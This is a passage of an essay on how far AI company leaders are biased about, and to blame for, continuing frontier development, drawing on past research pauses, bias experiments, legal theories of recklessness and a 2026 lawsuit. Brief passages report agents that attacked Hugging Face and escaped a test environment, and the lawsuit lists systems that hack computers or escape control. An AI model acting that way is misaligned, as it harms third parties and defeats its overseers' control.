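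Flu researchers paused later, after they had done the crucial experiments. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year, then resumed in countries that had settled their safety rules. Both teams published their results during the pause, so it delayed further experiments but didn't keep the existing findings secret. The US government stopped funding similar research in 2014 and allowed it again in 2017 under a new review process, but neither measure bound scientists with other funding.

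Scientists called for restraint on mirror bacteria before anyone could build one. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things generally use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise such an organism, and that natural predators might not keep it in check. They urged researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards a mirror cell, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that goal. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to decide against making one when they were able to.

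### How these cases compare with AI

| Case | Who could do the work | Commercial stakes | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A small number of mostly university laboratories | Low at the time | Hard, because the experiments fit in an ordinary laboratory |
| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | A few dozen specialists with secure laboratories | Low; public grants paid for most of it | Moderate, because few laboratories were suitable |
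| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Nobody yet, though a few teams could work towards it | Low for whole organisms, higher for mirror-image medicines | Fairly easy for now, because the work needs rare materials and skills |
| Frontier AI | A handful of US companies, with Chinese companies months behind | Very high | Mixed; large data centres are easy to see, but not what runs in them |

AI differs most from the other cases in how much money is at stake. There are no more developers than there were laboratories observing the earlier pauses, and a large training run is harder to hide than a test-tube experiment. Nobody could police the recombinant DNA moratorium, but it held, probably because a researcher who cheated had little to gain and a reputation to lose. Herbert Boyer, who had signed Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year after Asilomar. Berg wrote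 in 2008 that scientists need to act early, because it is too late once company researchers dominate a field. If he was right, professional agreement alone is unlikely to stop frontier developers, and governments would need to enforce a pause.

These examples can't show how often scientists hold back. People remember them because they were dramatic, while a researcher who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves little record. All three cases of restraint also come from biology, where scientists depended heavily on public money and shared a tradition of safety rules.

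Even a few cases can disprove a general claim. Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible" can't be a general law about when technology happens, since Berg and his colleagues could have done their experiments in 1974 and chose to wait. Los Alamos also counts against the hope that people who join a race to stop one rival will leave once that rival is gone. None of the three cases involved scientists giving up, for years, something they already knew how to build and that would have made them rich.

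## Can leaders judge their own case fairly?

Yoshua Bengio's colleagues warned him for years that deep learning could lead to something dangerous, and he played down their warnings. In his open letter of October 2026, Bengio called this "motivated reasoning" and said he had believed "what I needed to believe" so he could keep doing work he loved. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a solution in time. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, he realised that AI was much further along than he had assumed and decided to devote his life to reducing its risks.

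Bengio's story describes a plausible way to go wrong, although people who change sides can be too hard on their earlier selves, and the story suited a letter that urged other researchers to think again. In his account, a strong attachment to the work was enough to mislead him, even without billions of dollars at stake. The leaders of frontier developers have said they feel the same attachment, and most of them have more to lose by stopping than Bengio did.

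### Experiments on self-serving judgement

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber gave people an easy way to avoid finding out whom their choices would hurt. In the basic version, each participant chose between option A, which paid them $6 and an anonymous partner $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013) reports that 74% chose B, giving up $1 so that their partner would get $4 more.

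In another version, there was a 50% chance that the partner's payments were swapped between the two options, so that A would be better for both people. The chooser could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% never clicked. Of those, 86% chose A, accepting a 50% chance of leaving their partner with $1. Only 25% of the people who clicked and learned that A would hurt their partner chose it. Larson and Capra confirmed these findings in a double-blind experiment (*Exploiting moral wiggle room*, 2009).

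The original researchers concluded that many people's apparent preference for fairness is an illusion. Spiekermann suggests that some people instead sincerely think fairness requires less of them when they aren't sure their choice will do harm. That would be an unfortunate principle for an AI developer, because the company could reduce its obligations by learning less about the harm it might do.

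Frontier developers run many tests for dangerous capabilities, so they aren't simply refusing to find out what their models can do. They may be more tempted to avoid finding out whether their rivals would agree to stop. A leader who believes that nobody else would agree has a convenient reason to continue, and would lose that reason by making a serious offer that a rival accepted.

People can also change their idea of what is fair. In an experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann also describes, pairs of participants each stuffed ten envelopes. Konow credited one of them with more money per envelope and told both that the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid participant divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. The same person then divided money between two strangers who had been in the same situation. After Konow excluded people whose choices didn't fit his theory, 39% favoured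 the better-paid stranger, although they had nothing to gain. People who had only decided for strangers split the money equally. Some of the first group seem to have convinced themselves of a new principle of fairness.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tested whether people's predictions also follow their interests. They randomly assigned 98 business students to be plaintiffs or defendants in a mock lawsuit over a road accident, with $100,000 at stake. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence, then said what settlement would be fair and guessed what a judge who had read the same material had awarded. Students earned a reward for guessing close to the actual award of $30,560. In the 26 pairs who received no special instructions, plaintiffs still guessed about $22,000 more than defendants on average.

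People judge fairness in favour of their own side in the same way. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute this bias to selective evaluation of the evidence. They also found signs of it outside the laboratory, in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

The researchers assigned the students to sides at random, so the students' earlier opinions can't explain the gap between the two sides. But AI leaders chose their side, and someone who already thought the risks were manageable would be more likely to start an AI company. A leader's optimism may therefore have come before the money and the excitement.

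The other 23 pairs in the mock lawsuit had to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between their guesses fell to less than $5,000, and only 4% of them failed to settle, compared with 35% of the pairs who made no list. In earlier research by the same group, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

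This suggests that leaders may not overcome the problem just by being aware of it. Bengio asks researchers to reflect honestly, and Altman has said that companies "cannot let egos or incentives for profit" get in the way (The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026). Such intentions may achieve little unless people also write out the arguments against their own position. Before a large training run, for example, a leader could list the best reasons not to go ahead and the test results that would make the company stop.

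### What the leaders stand to gain

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that each of the seven co-founders sold about $280 million of shares in the offering. Amodei's remaining shares were worth $19.7 billion at the offering price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, and the typical employee could have more than $40 million.

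All seven co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charitable causes, although the pledge isn't legally binding. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Amodei had begun to do this by September, when about 4.6 million of the 245 million shares under his name were in charitable funds and no longer belonged to him. If he keeps the pledge in full, he will still have almost $4 billion at the offer price. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive, but it may also help him justify the money to himself. He still has an interest in the share price, because a founder who wants to fund good causes can do more when the shares are worth more.

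Bengio accepts that chief executives face pressure from shareholders. At Anthropic, however, the co-founders control 50.1% of the shareholder votes. As long as the co-founders vote together, other investors can't outvote them, though the company still needs investors' money.

Greg Brockman holds a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion and testified that he had never put his own money into the company (AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026)). Sam Altman has no direct stake. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* puts his salary at about $76,000 a year and says that most of his wealth comes from investments in other companies. He now regrets turning down shares, partly because people trust him less without them. When an interviewer asked whether he did the job for power instead, Altman replied that this "would be closer to true" (Dina's *Sam Altman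 says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026)). He said he wanted the most interesting and most impactful job in the world, and to leave a mark. A leader who feels that way has a great deal to lose by stopping, even without shares.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which has many other businesses. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million in 2014, according to Mint's *Why Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google in 2014*. Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026 to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held only 0.02% of the company in July 2025, when Pringle (2025) put his wealth at $1.1 billion. By comparison, each Anthropic co-founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic. Google also has a large stake in Anthropic, so it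 gains when this rival does well.

None of this shows what the leaders would believe if they had nothing to gain. Altman, who has no shares in OpenAI, postponed its IPO, citing safety, while Amodei went ahead with Anthropic's. We would expect this if money influenced their decisions, but the companies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even completely unselfish leaders could take a dangerous step too often if each could take it alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that it would be too risky, but the twentieth thinks the benefits are greater and goes ahead, which affects everyone. In effect, the most optimistic country decides for all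 of them, and that country is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose five developers are each considering a step that is too dangerous, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. For *N* developers who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

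The unilateralist's curse doesn't depend on anyone being selfish or biased, but bias makes it worse. Suppose five developers judge independently, and wanting to continue raises each one's chance of error from 10% to 20%. The chance that at least one goes ahead would then rise from about 41% to about 67%.

The simple model applies when any member of a group can act alone, each relies on their own judgement of the common good, and it doesn't matter which of them acts. Frontier AI fits this only partly. A single developer might be able to endanger everyone, but leaders believe it matters a great deal who builds the most capable models. Their mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because they read the same research and use similar methods. If all five leaders always made the same mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead would stay at 10%, and if their mistakes overlapped only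 partly, it would be between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises when any one member of a group can block an action. If a joint pause needs every developer's agreement, the least worried leader can prevent it, even if all the others are right to want it.

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways to follow it:

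- **Share evidence and reasoning.** This may settle the disagreement, though people often still disagree after a full discussion.
- **Adjust for being the optimist.** Each person asks how good the step would look if everyone else had judged it a bad idea. In one version of their model, the more people there are who could act, the larger the benefit each should require before going ahead.
- **Defer to the group.** People keep their own opinions but follow a law, an established institution or a majority vote.

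Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among only those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. This problem is serious for AI because a poll of the heads of frontier developers would leave out nearly everyone who decided against building frontier models, along with the billions of people at risk.

Lone dissenters have also done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues discuss his case and admit that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Its examples include Oskar Schindler,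 who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who persuaded few fellow doctors that washing their hands would save patients. It calls for arguments about specific harms instead of a general rule of deference.

That is reasonable advice for most of life, but these dissenters are poor models for a frontier developer. Schindler was rescuing people from a crime, and doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong. Neither put the whole world at risk on his own judgement. One commenter on the essay suggested "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally," which is a good compromise.

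### Should Amodei set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, raised similar doubts about Amodei's September essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But he argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's flotation.

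Amodei proposed outside evaluators at every frontier developer, common rules for companies in democracies, and coordination with China. Karpf thinks these could be good ideas but says they all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its competitors to adopt tests and audits Anthropic already uses. He also expects Anthropic to revise the proposals whenever they get in its way. He would rather have government regulators, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, enforce rules and hold companies liable for harm. He thinks an industry shouldn't design its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well.

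Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced two months later, suggests Amodei will sometimes put safety before speed, which counts against Karpf's more cynical prediction. But the delay doesn't resolve Karpf's main objection, because Amodei still decided how long it would last and what would end it.

A rule can also be good for both Anthropic and the public. If Anthropic already runs a useful safety test, requiring its competitors to run the same test would help Anthropic commercially and might make everyone safer. Karpf's argument is a reason to examine Amodei's proposals closely and have somebody else enforce them, not to reject them.

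### Why an interested person may still be right

The critics have motives too. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, wants to recruit the researchers he was writing to. In his letter, he mentions that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work on safe AI, and that he has a plan to secure billions more. Bengio has no shareholders to please, but he believes in LawZero's work, and it can raise money and hire people more easily when the companies appear more reckless.

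People on both sides have motives, so it is more useful to ask which of a speaker's claims are convenient for that speaker. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic was not clearly on track to align superintelligence is more credible because it was awkward for his employer. The belief that Anthropic must keep building anyway is convenient for everyone who works there, so outsiders have more reason to ask for independent evidence of it.

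Leaders can reply that they know much more than their critics, and Bengio accepts that they do. But what they know isn't all reassuring, since Samuel Marks says concern at Anthropic tends to rise with seniority. Knowing more doesn't remove bias either. Both sides in the mock lawsuit had all the evidence and still made different predictions.

Even a biased person can have a good argument. A drug company profits when people believe in its new medicine, but the medicine may still work. Regulators ask for trial results instead of studying the owner's character. Similarly, Amodei's wealth doesn't make his claims about Chinese competition false, and outsiders can check them.

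A leader's interests matter more when outsiders have only the leader's word. If a leader says that a model is safe enough to release, and the evidence is confidential, people have to decide how far to trust the leader's judgement. Interests can also affect which arguments a leader looks for, so a set of sound arguments can still be one-sided.

### Letting outsiders check

The non-profit that governs OpenAI could act as a check on the company's leaders, but its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI's shares. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The non-profit's directors may have no personal stake, but a decision to slow OpenAI down could greatly reduce the money they can spend on good causes.

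Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are further removed from the profits. According to the passage of Amodei's essay that Karpf quotes, these evaluators are also meant to report incidents and help assess models' alignment both during and after training. If they can see the confidential evidence and publish what they find, the public will not have to rely entirely on a leader's word.

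The evaluators still lack some of the access they were promised, and Karpf doubts that they can stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and if the evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees working beside them, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. If investors in Anthropic pay them well, they will depend on those investors. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

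Karpf's prediction is based on other industries and may not hold here, since some evaluators may care enough about the work to turn down better-paid jobs. His point about the law is harder to answer. He quotes a blogger, SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluation group Amodei named as an example, has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". An evaluator in that position can embarrass a company but can't make it stop. Giving evaluators a legal right of access, and pay that doesn't come from the company or its investors, would remove much of this weakness.

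Even with better access, evaluators couldn't settle every question on which a leader may be biased. They might estimate how likely a model is to cause a disaster, but they have no more right than the chief executive to decide for everyone else whether a 2% chance is acceptable.

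## Do good motives reduce blame?

Leaders who misjudge whether their own work is justified may still mean well. Suppose it is wrong, at least for now, to keep building more capable AI. The hope of curing disease can't make the work permissible, but it might be an excuse that makes the leader less to blame than someone who did the same thing for money.

### What makes risk-taking reckless

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, distinguishes four kinds of fault. People act purposely if they want a harmful result, and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They act recklessly if they know about a serious risk and take it without good enough reason, and negligently if they should have noticed such a risk but didn't. Greenberg (2023) explains in *Awareness and the Recklessness/Negligence Distinction* that awareness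 usually separates recklessness from negligence, and that many serious crimes require at least recklessness.

AI leaders don't want a catastrophe and aren't certain of one, so the charge that might fit them is recklessness. Section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code defines this as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, considering what the accused knew and "the nature and purpose" of the conduct.

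That phrase lets a good purpose count in someone's favor. Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains Hawaii's version of the rule, quotes the Code's chief drafter on a surgeon whose operation will very probably kill the patient. The surgeon isn't reckless if they reasonably think the patient "has no other, safer chance". The surgeon's purpose makes the risk justifiable, which goes further than reducing blame.

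A leader who wants to cure disease has the right kind of purpose but may not meet the drafter's other conditions. The leader would need reasonable grounds for thinking that no safer route, such as specialised systems or a slower schedule, would lead to the cures. The leader's case also differs from that of the surgeon, who endangers only the patient who hopes to benefit.

Private curiosity counts for much less. Simons (2010), in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, discusses a careful driver named Deborah who gets only the slightest enjoyment from driving. Simons thinks her trips are justifiable if other road users wouldn't object to such a small risk. So a private pleasure can justify a tiny risk that nearly everyone accepts, but it falls far short of justifying a serious risk of mass death.

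The Code gives no formula for weighing purpose against risk. The drafter admitted that any general statement of the test would be circular, and left the judgement to the jury.

### Risks as the leader sees them

In their 2009 book *Crime and Culpability*, the legal theorists Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, writing with Stephen Morse, propose replacing the four kinds of fault with a single one. People are culpable if the risks they believe they are imposing outweigh their reasons for imposing them. *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter of the book, argues that recklessness depends on how large the person believed the risk was, not on its actual size. The good that people hope to do also counts only in proportion to how likely they think they are to achieve it.

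Suppose a leader believes that a training run has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone, which means 800,000 expected deaths. They also believe it has a 5% chance of leading to cures that save ten million people, which means 500,000 expected lives saved. If every life counts equally, the leader is culpable by their own estimates. They would not be culpable if they put the chance of cures at 10%, because the expected number of lives saved would then be a million.

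On this theory, blame doesn't depend on whether the harm happens. A driver who speeds round a blind curve and just misses another car is as culpable as one who hits it and kills everyone inside. A leader who took an unjustified risk would be no less culpable if nothing went wrong.

Alexander and Ferzan also sort reasons by their effect on blame. As Simons quotes them, evil reasons increase blame substantially, trivial reasons leave it unchanged, and "decent" reasons reduce it substantially without justifying the act. The weightiest reasons justify or fully excuse the act. If continuing to build more capable AI is wrong, a sincere hope of curing disease seems to belong among the decent reasons. Curiosity about how intelligence works is more respectable than thrill-seeking, which they call frivolous, but they don't offer a complete list of reasons.

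But their sample jury instructions also count any justifying reason that the person knew about, even if it didn't motivate them. So if a leader driven by curiosity knows that the work might produce cures, those possible cures also count in the leader's favor. That leader would then be no more culpable than a colleague who does identical work in the hope of saving patients.

This seems too generous to a leader who wouldn't have cared if the cures had been impossible. People usually blame someone partly for how little they cared about those they endangered. *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing* argues that someone who intentionally but reluctantly harms another person often shows more concern for the victim than a callous person who acts recklessly. By that measure, leaders who agonise over the danger deserve less blame than leaders who are indifferent to it, provided their concern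 affects what they do. Jeff Clune, for instance, has lost sleep over self-improving AI, which suggests that he cares but also shows that he knows about the risk. Holding back a profitable model would be better evidence of concern than losing sleep.

The theory also implies that a leader who sincerely believes the risk is close to zero is hardly culpable, while a worried leader who does the same thing may be very culpable. Lawford-Smith, in a review of *Crime and Culpability*, objects that this makes negligence and stupidity into excuses. It also gives people a reason to convince themselves that their risks were small. Lawford-Smith would rather ask how large the risk was given the evidence. That is the better standard for a frontier developer, because its leaders have the money and staff to examine the evidence.

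Even Alexander and Ferzan do not excuse people for believing that their reasons justified the risk. As Lawford-Smith describes their test, a court considers the risks and reasons as the person saw them, but decides for itself whether those reasons were good enough. So if a leader believes there is a 2% risk of extinction, sincerely thinking that the risk is worth taking for the sake of knowledge is no defence.

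### Can a leader claim not to have known?

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, so they can't plausibly say they never considered it. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic also told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe.

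But recklessness concerns the risk of a particular act. Someone can think that AI will become extremely dangerous and still believe that this year's model is safe. Altman takes roughly this position when he says that OpenAI has never run a 10% risk of destroying humanity. A general warning from 2023 is therefore weaker evidence of recklessness than a warning about a company's own systems. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Any developer that gives similar agents similar freedom now would find it hard to claim that it didn't know what they might do.

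Developers might also say that they keep dangerous models under control until release. Alexander and Ferzan would accept this from someone who truly believed it, because they think people become culpable only when they let a risk out of their control. Someone who lights a long fuse isn't yet culpable while they are certain they can put it out. But Alexander and Ferzan think few people are that certain. A person carrying a loaded gun will often know that it might go off if dropped, and so already imposes a small risk. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so its leaders have good reason to doubt that containment always works.

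### Sincere mistakes about right and wrong

A leader can have the facts right and still make a moral mistake, for example by thinking it is acceptable for a company to expose everyone to a 2% risk without asking them. Philosophers disagree about whether sincerity excuses this kind of mistake.

Gideon Rosen thinks that it often does. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), he considers an ancient Hittite lord who owned slaves in a society where hardly anyone questioned slavery. Owning slaves was wrong, but Rosen doubts that the lord was to blame for failing to see this. His argument runs as follows:

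1. People who act wrongly out of ignorance are to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from some earlier failure for which they are to blame, such as refusing to think or ask questions.
3. If they didn't realise that the earlier failure was wrong, they are to blame for it only if they are to blame for that ignorance too, and so on.
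4. So blame must eventually go back to a moment when they did something they knew was wrong.

In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Elizabeth Harman argues that moral ignorance doesn't excuse wrongdoing. Her example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Harman thinks people can be to blame for a false moral belief even after reflecting on it carefully, because holding it can itself involve caring too little about what matters. She accepts that ignorance of ordinary facts can excuse, as when someone serves a guest food without knowing that it is poisoned.

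AI leaders differ from the Hittite lord because critics, and even their own employees, keep telling them that they may be doing wrong. Both Rosen and Harman would blame a leader who refused to listen, knowing that they ought to. Rosen would probably excuse a leader who listened, thought hard and still concluded that the work was right, but Harman would not.

Harman's view is convincing about Max, since innocent people's lives obviously matter more than a gang's profits. It seems harsher when the question is difficult. People who care a great deal about both avoiding a small risk of extinction and curing millions of people sooner disagree about how to weigh them, so a wrong answer isn't good evidence of indifference. But a leader who gave no weight to people outside the company's home country, or thought their consent was irrelevant because they couldn't stop the work, would look more like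 Max.

Rosen's view isn't always lenient. He would have no reason to excuse a leader or an engineer who privately thinks that nobody should be building these models yet but carries on for the salary, because that person is knowingly doing what they believe is wrong.

### Choosing not to find out

Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses people who could have known better. In one example, a doctor gives a premature baby a high concentration of oxygen, blinding the baby. The doctor meant to help and didn't know about the danger, but had failed to read the latest medical journal, which warned against the treatment. Smith separates this earlier failure, which she calls the "benighting" act, from the unwitting harm that follows.

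The doctor's wish to help the baby doesn't excuse the failure to read the journal, though it is hard to say what the doctor is to blame for. If the doctor is to blame only for not reading, then the doctor is no worse than a colleague who skipped the same journal but had no premature patients that month. If the doctor is also to blame for the baby's blindness, then the difference between the two doctors is largely luck.

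A company leader might make the same kind of mistake by cancelling a test that could delay a release, or by never asking rivals whether they would agree to slow down. Experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that the temptation is real. The leader's reason for not finding out also matters. Simons describes a courier who thinks there is a 1% chance that a suitcase contains drugs, and doesn't look inside in order to keep making money with the gang. Simons considers this about as bad as carrying the suitcase when 90% sure that it contains drugs. A courier motivated by friendship for a person they admired would be less to blame. Similarly, it is worse to avoid a safety test to protect a share price than to postpone it because the researchers are busy with a more urgent one.

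American law sometimes holds people responsible for causing their own ignorance. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who gets drunk voluntarily and fails to notice a risk counts as reckless if they would have noticed it sober. The Code's drafter also defended punishing some negligence, arguing that it gives people "an additional motive to take care". If ignorance always excused AI developers, they would have less reason to investigate.

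### Dirty hands

Some leaders might accept that their work wrongs people but say that somebody has to do it. Michael Walzer discussed this kind of position in *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973). In his example, rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings around the capital, and a captured rebel probably knows where they are. A newly elected politician believes that torture is always wrong but orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the politician may have done what the situation required but is still guilty. He expects a good politician to feel that guilt and not explain it away.

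Walzer's case doesn't excuse the politician, because he is still guilty. It also doesn't help a leader whose choice was wrong all things considered, since the politician had to choose torture to prevent something worse. An AI founder would first have to show that continuing prevented something worse, such as a more reckless company building the same model.

Choosing to start an AI company doesn't by itself prevent a founder from claiming dirty hands, because Walzer's politician also chose to seek power. But voters elected the politician and can remove them, and the politician didn't plant the bombs. A founder who enters a race makes it more intense, and may later cite that intensity as the reason for not stopping. Part of the blame then belongs to the decision to enter. Amodei could reply that OpenAI and Google were already racing when he founded Anthropic in 2021, so he didn't create the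 emergency, though he may have made it worse.

Walzer also thought that people with dirty hands should be penalized for what they have done. He admired the assassins in Albert Camus' play *The Just Assassins*, who accept execution as the punishment for killing. Similarly, a founder who admits to wronging the public for its own good could be expected to support laws that make the company pay for any harm it causes. A founder who says the wrong was necessary but opposes such liability accepts only part of Walzer's argument.

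### Sharing responsibility

Chief executives don't build models alone. *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, examines how people share in wrongdoing. One of its main examples is the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in 1994, in camps controlled by people who had just committed genocide. The agencies saved lives but also helped the killers regroup.

Lepora and Goodin separate people who carry out a wrong together from people who only contribute to someone else's wrong. They judge contributors by how bad the wrong is, how much the contribution matters to it, how freely the person acted and how much they knew. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes the contribution worse. They also think complicity may sometimes be the right choice on balance, for example when many people would starve if an agency left.

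On these criteria, the leaders of a frontier developer have the largest share. They decide what to train and when to release it, and they know the most. Senior researchers come next, especially those whose skills would be hard to replace. A junior engineer controls much less but can usually find another job. Safety researchers are in a position like the aid workers', because they may reduce the danger while helping the company keep going. Whether they should stay depends on which effect is larger.

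Investors supply money that developers need. Anyone who read Anthropic's prospectus was warned of the danger, but a person with a few shares has almost no influence, particularly as the co-founders control most of the votes. A large investor who demands faster releases is more to blame. Alexander and Ferzan, in *Reflections on Crime and Culpability*, treat merchants as a "hard case" when someone else uses their goods to do harm, and the companies that supply advanced chips are merchants of this kind.

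Governments are responsible mainly for what they fail to do, since only they can bind every company in a country. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Weak regulation may make it harder for a leader to act alone, which can reduce blame a little. But it doesn't entitle the company to go ahead, just as the lack of a speed limit doesn't entitle anyone to drive dangerously fast past a school.

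A person also isn't less to blame because others share the blame. Alexander and Ferzan imagine twenty people who each fire a rifle at a victim to join a gang, knowing that only one rifle is loaded but not which. They think it shouldn't matter who fired the live round, because all twenty took the same risk with the victim's life. If five developers each took the same unjustified risk and one of them caused a disaster, all five would be equally culpable, because only luck would separate the other four from the one that caused it.

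### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other US non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court in San Francisco. Athrappully reports that they want an immediate order to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, called the companies' practices "reckless" in a statement published in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

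This is a civil case, so the non-profits don't have to prove recklessness in the criminal sense. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
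- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The non-profits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. The non-profits say they were harmed themselves because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with AI's dangers. They also cite a California law that bars AI developers from using the defense that the AI acted autonomously.

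The leaders' warnings are central to the case. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also quotes warnings from Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The non-profits bringing the case accept the companies' warnings as true: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

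These statements are good evidence that the leaders knew of a danger, but weaker evidence of its size. Amodei's 25% covers bad outcomes in general, not only extinction. The complaint also presents a 2015 remark by Altman as an announcement. He said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In Today Headline's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, the plaintiff in an earlier Hawaii case quotes a fuller version that includes "I think" and "sort of", and concedes that Altman was probably joking.

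If AI company leaders learn that plaintiffs will quote their warnings in court, some may say less about the risks. Courts could make this less likely by relying more on incidents and internal test results than on interviews.

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By 13 November none of them had filed a response in court. OpenAI might repeat arguments it made in earlier suits. In the Hawaii case, it said regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. When Florida asked a judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight, OpenAI said it wanted policies that covered the whole industry, not one company. The November suit partly answers that objection because it covers five companies, though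 it can't bind developers in China.

AI users in Florida and California have made the opposite accusation, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX for allegedly restraining competition illegally by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If the San Francisco court ordered a freeze, the companies would have a better defense against the antitrust suit, because obeying a judge is different from making a deal with a competitor.

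## What can a leader do other than carry on?

Leaders of frontier AI developers can pause or slow development at their own company, offer to stop if rivals do, ask governments to restrict all developers, or resign. By December 2026, people in the industry had tried each of these, at least on a small scale.

| Option | What it costs | What it can change | Who has tried it |
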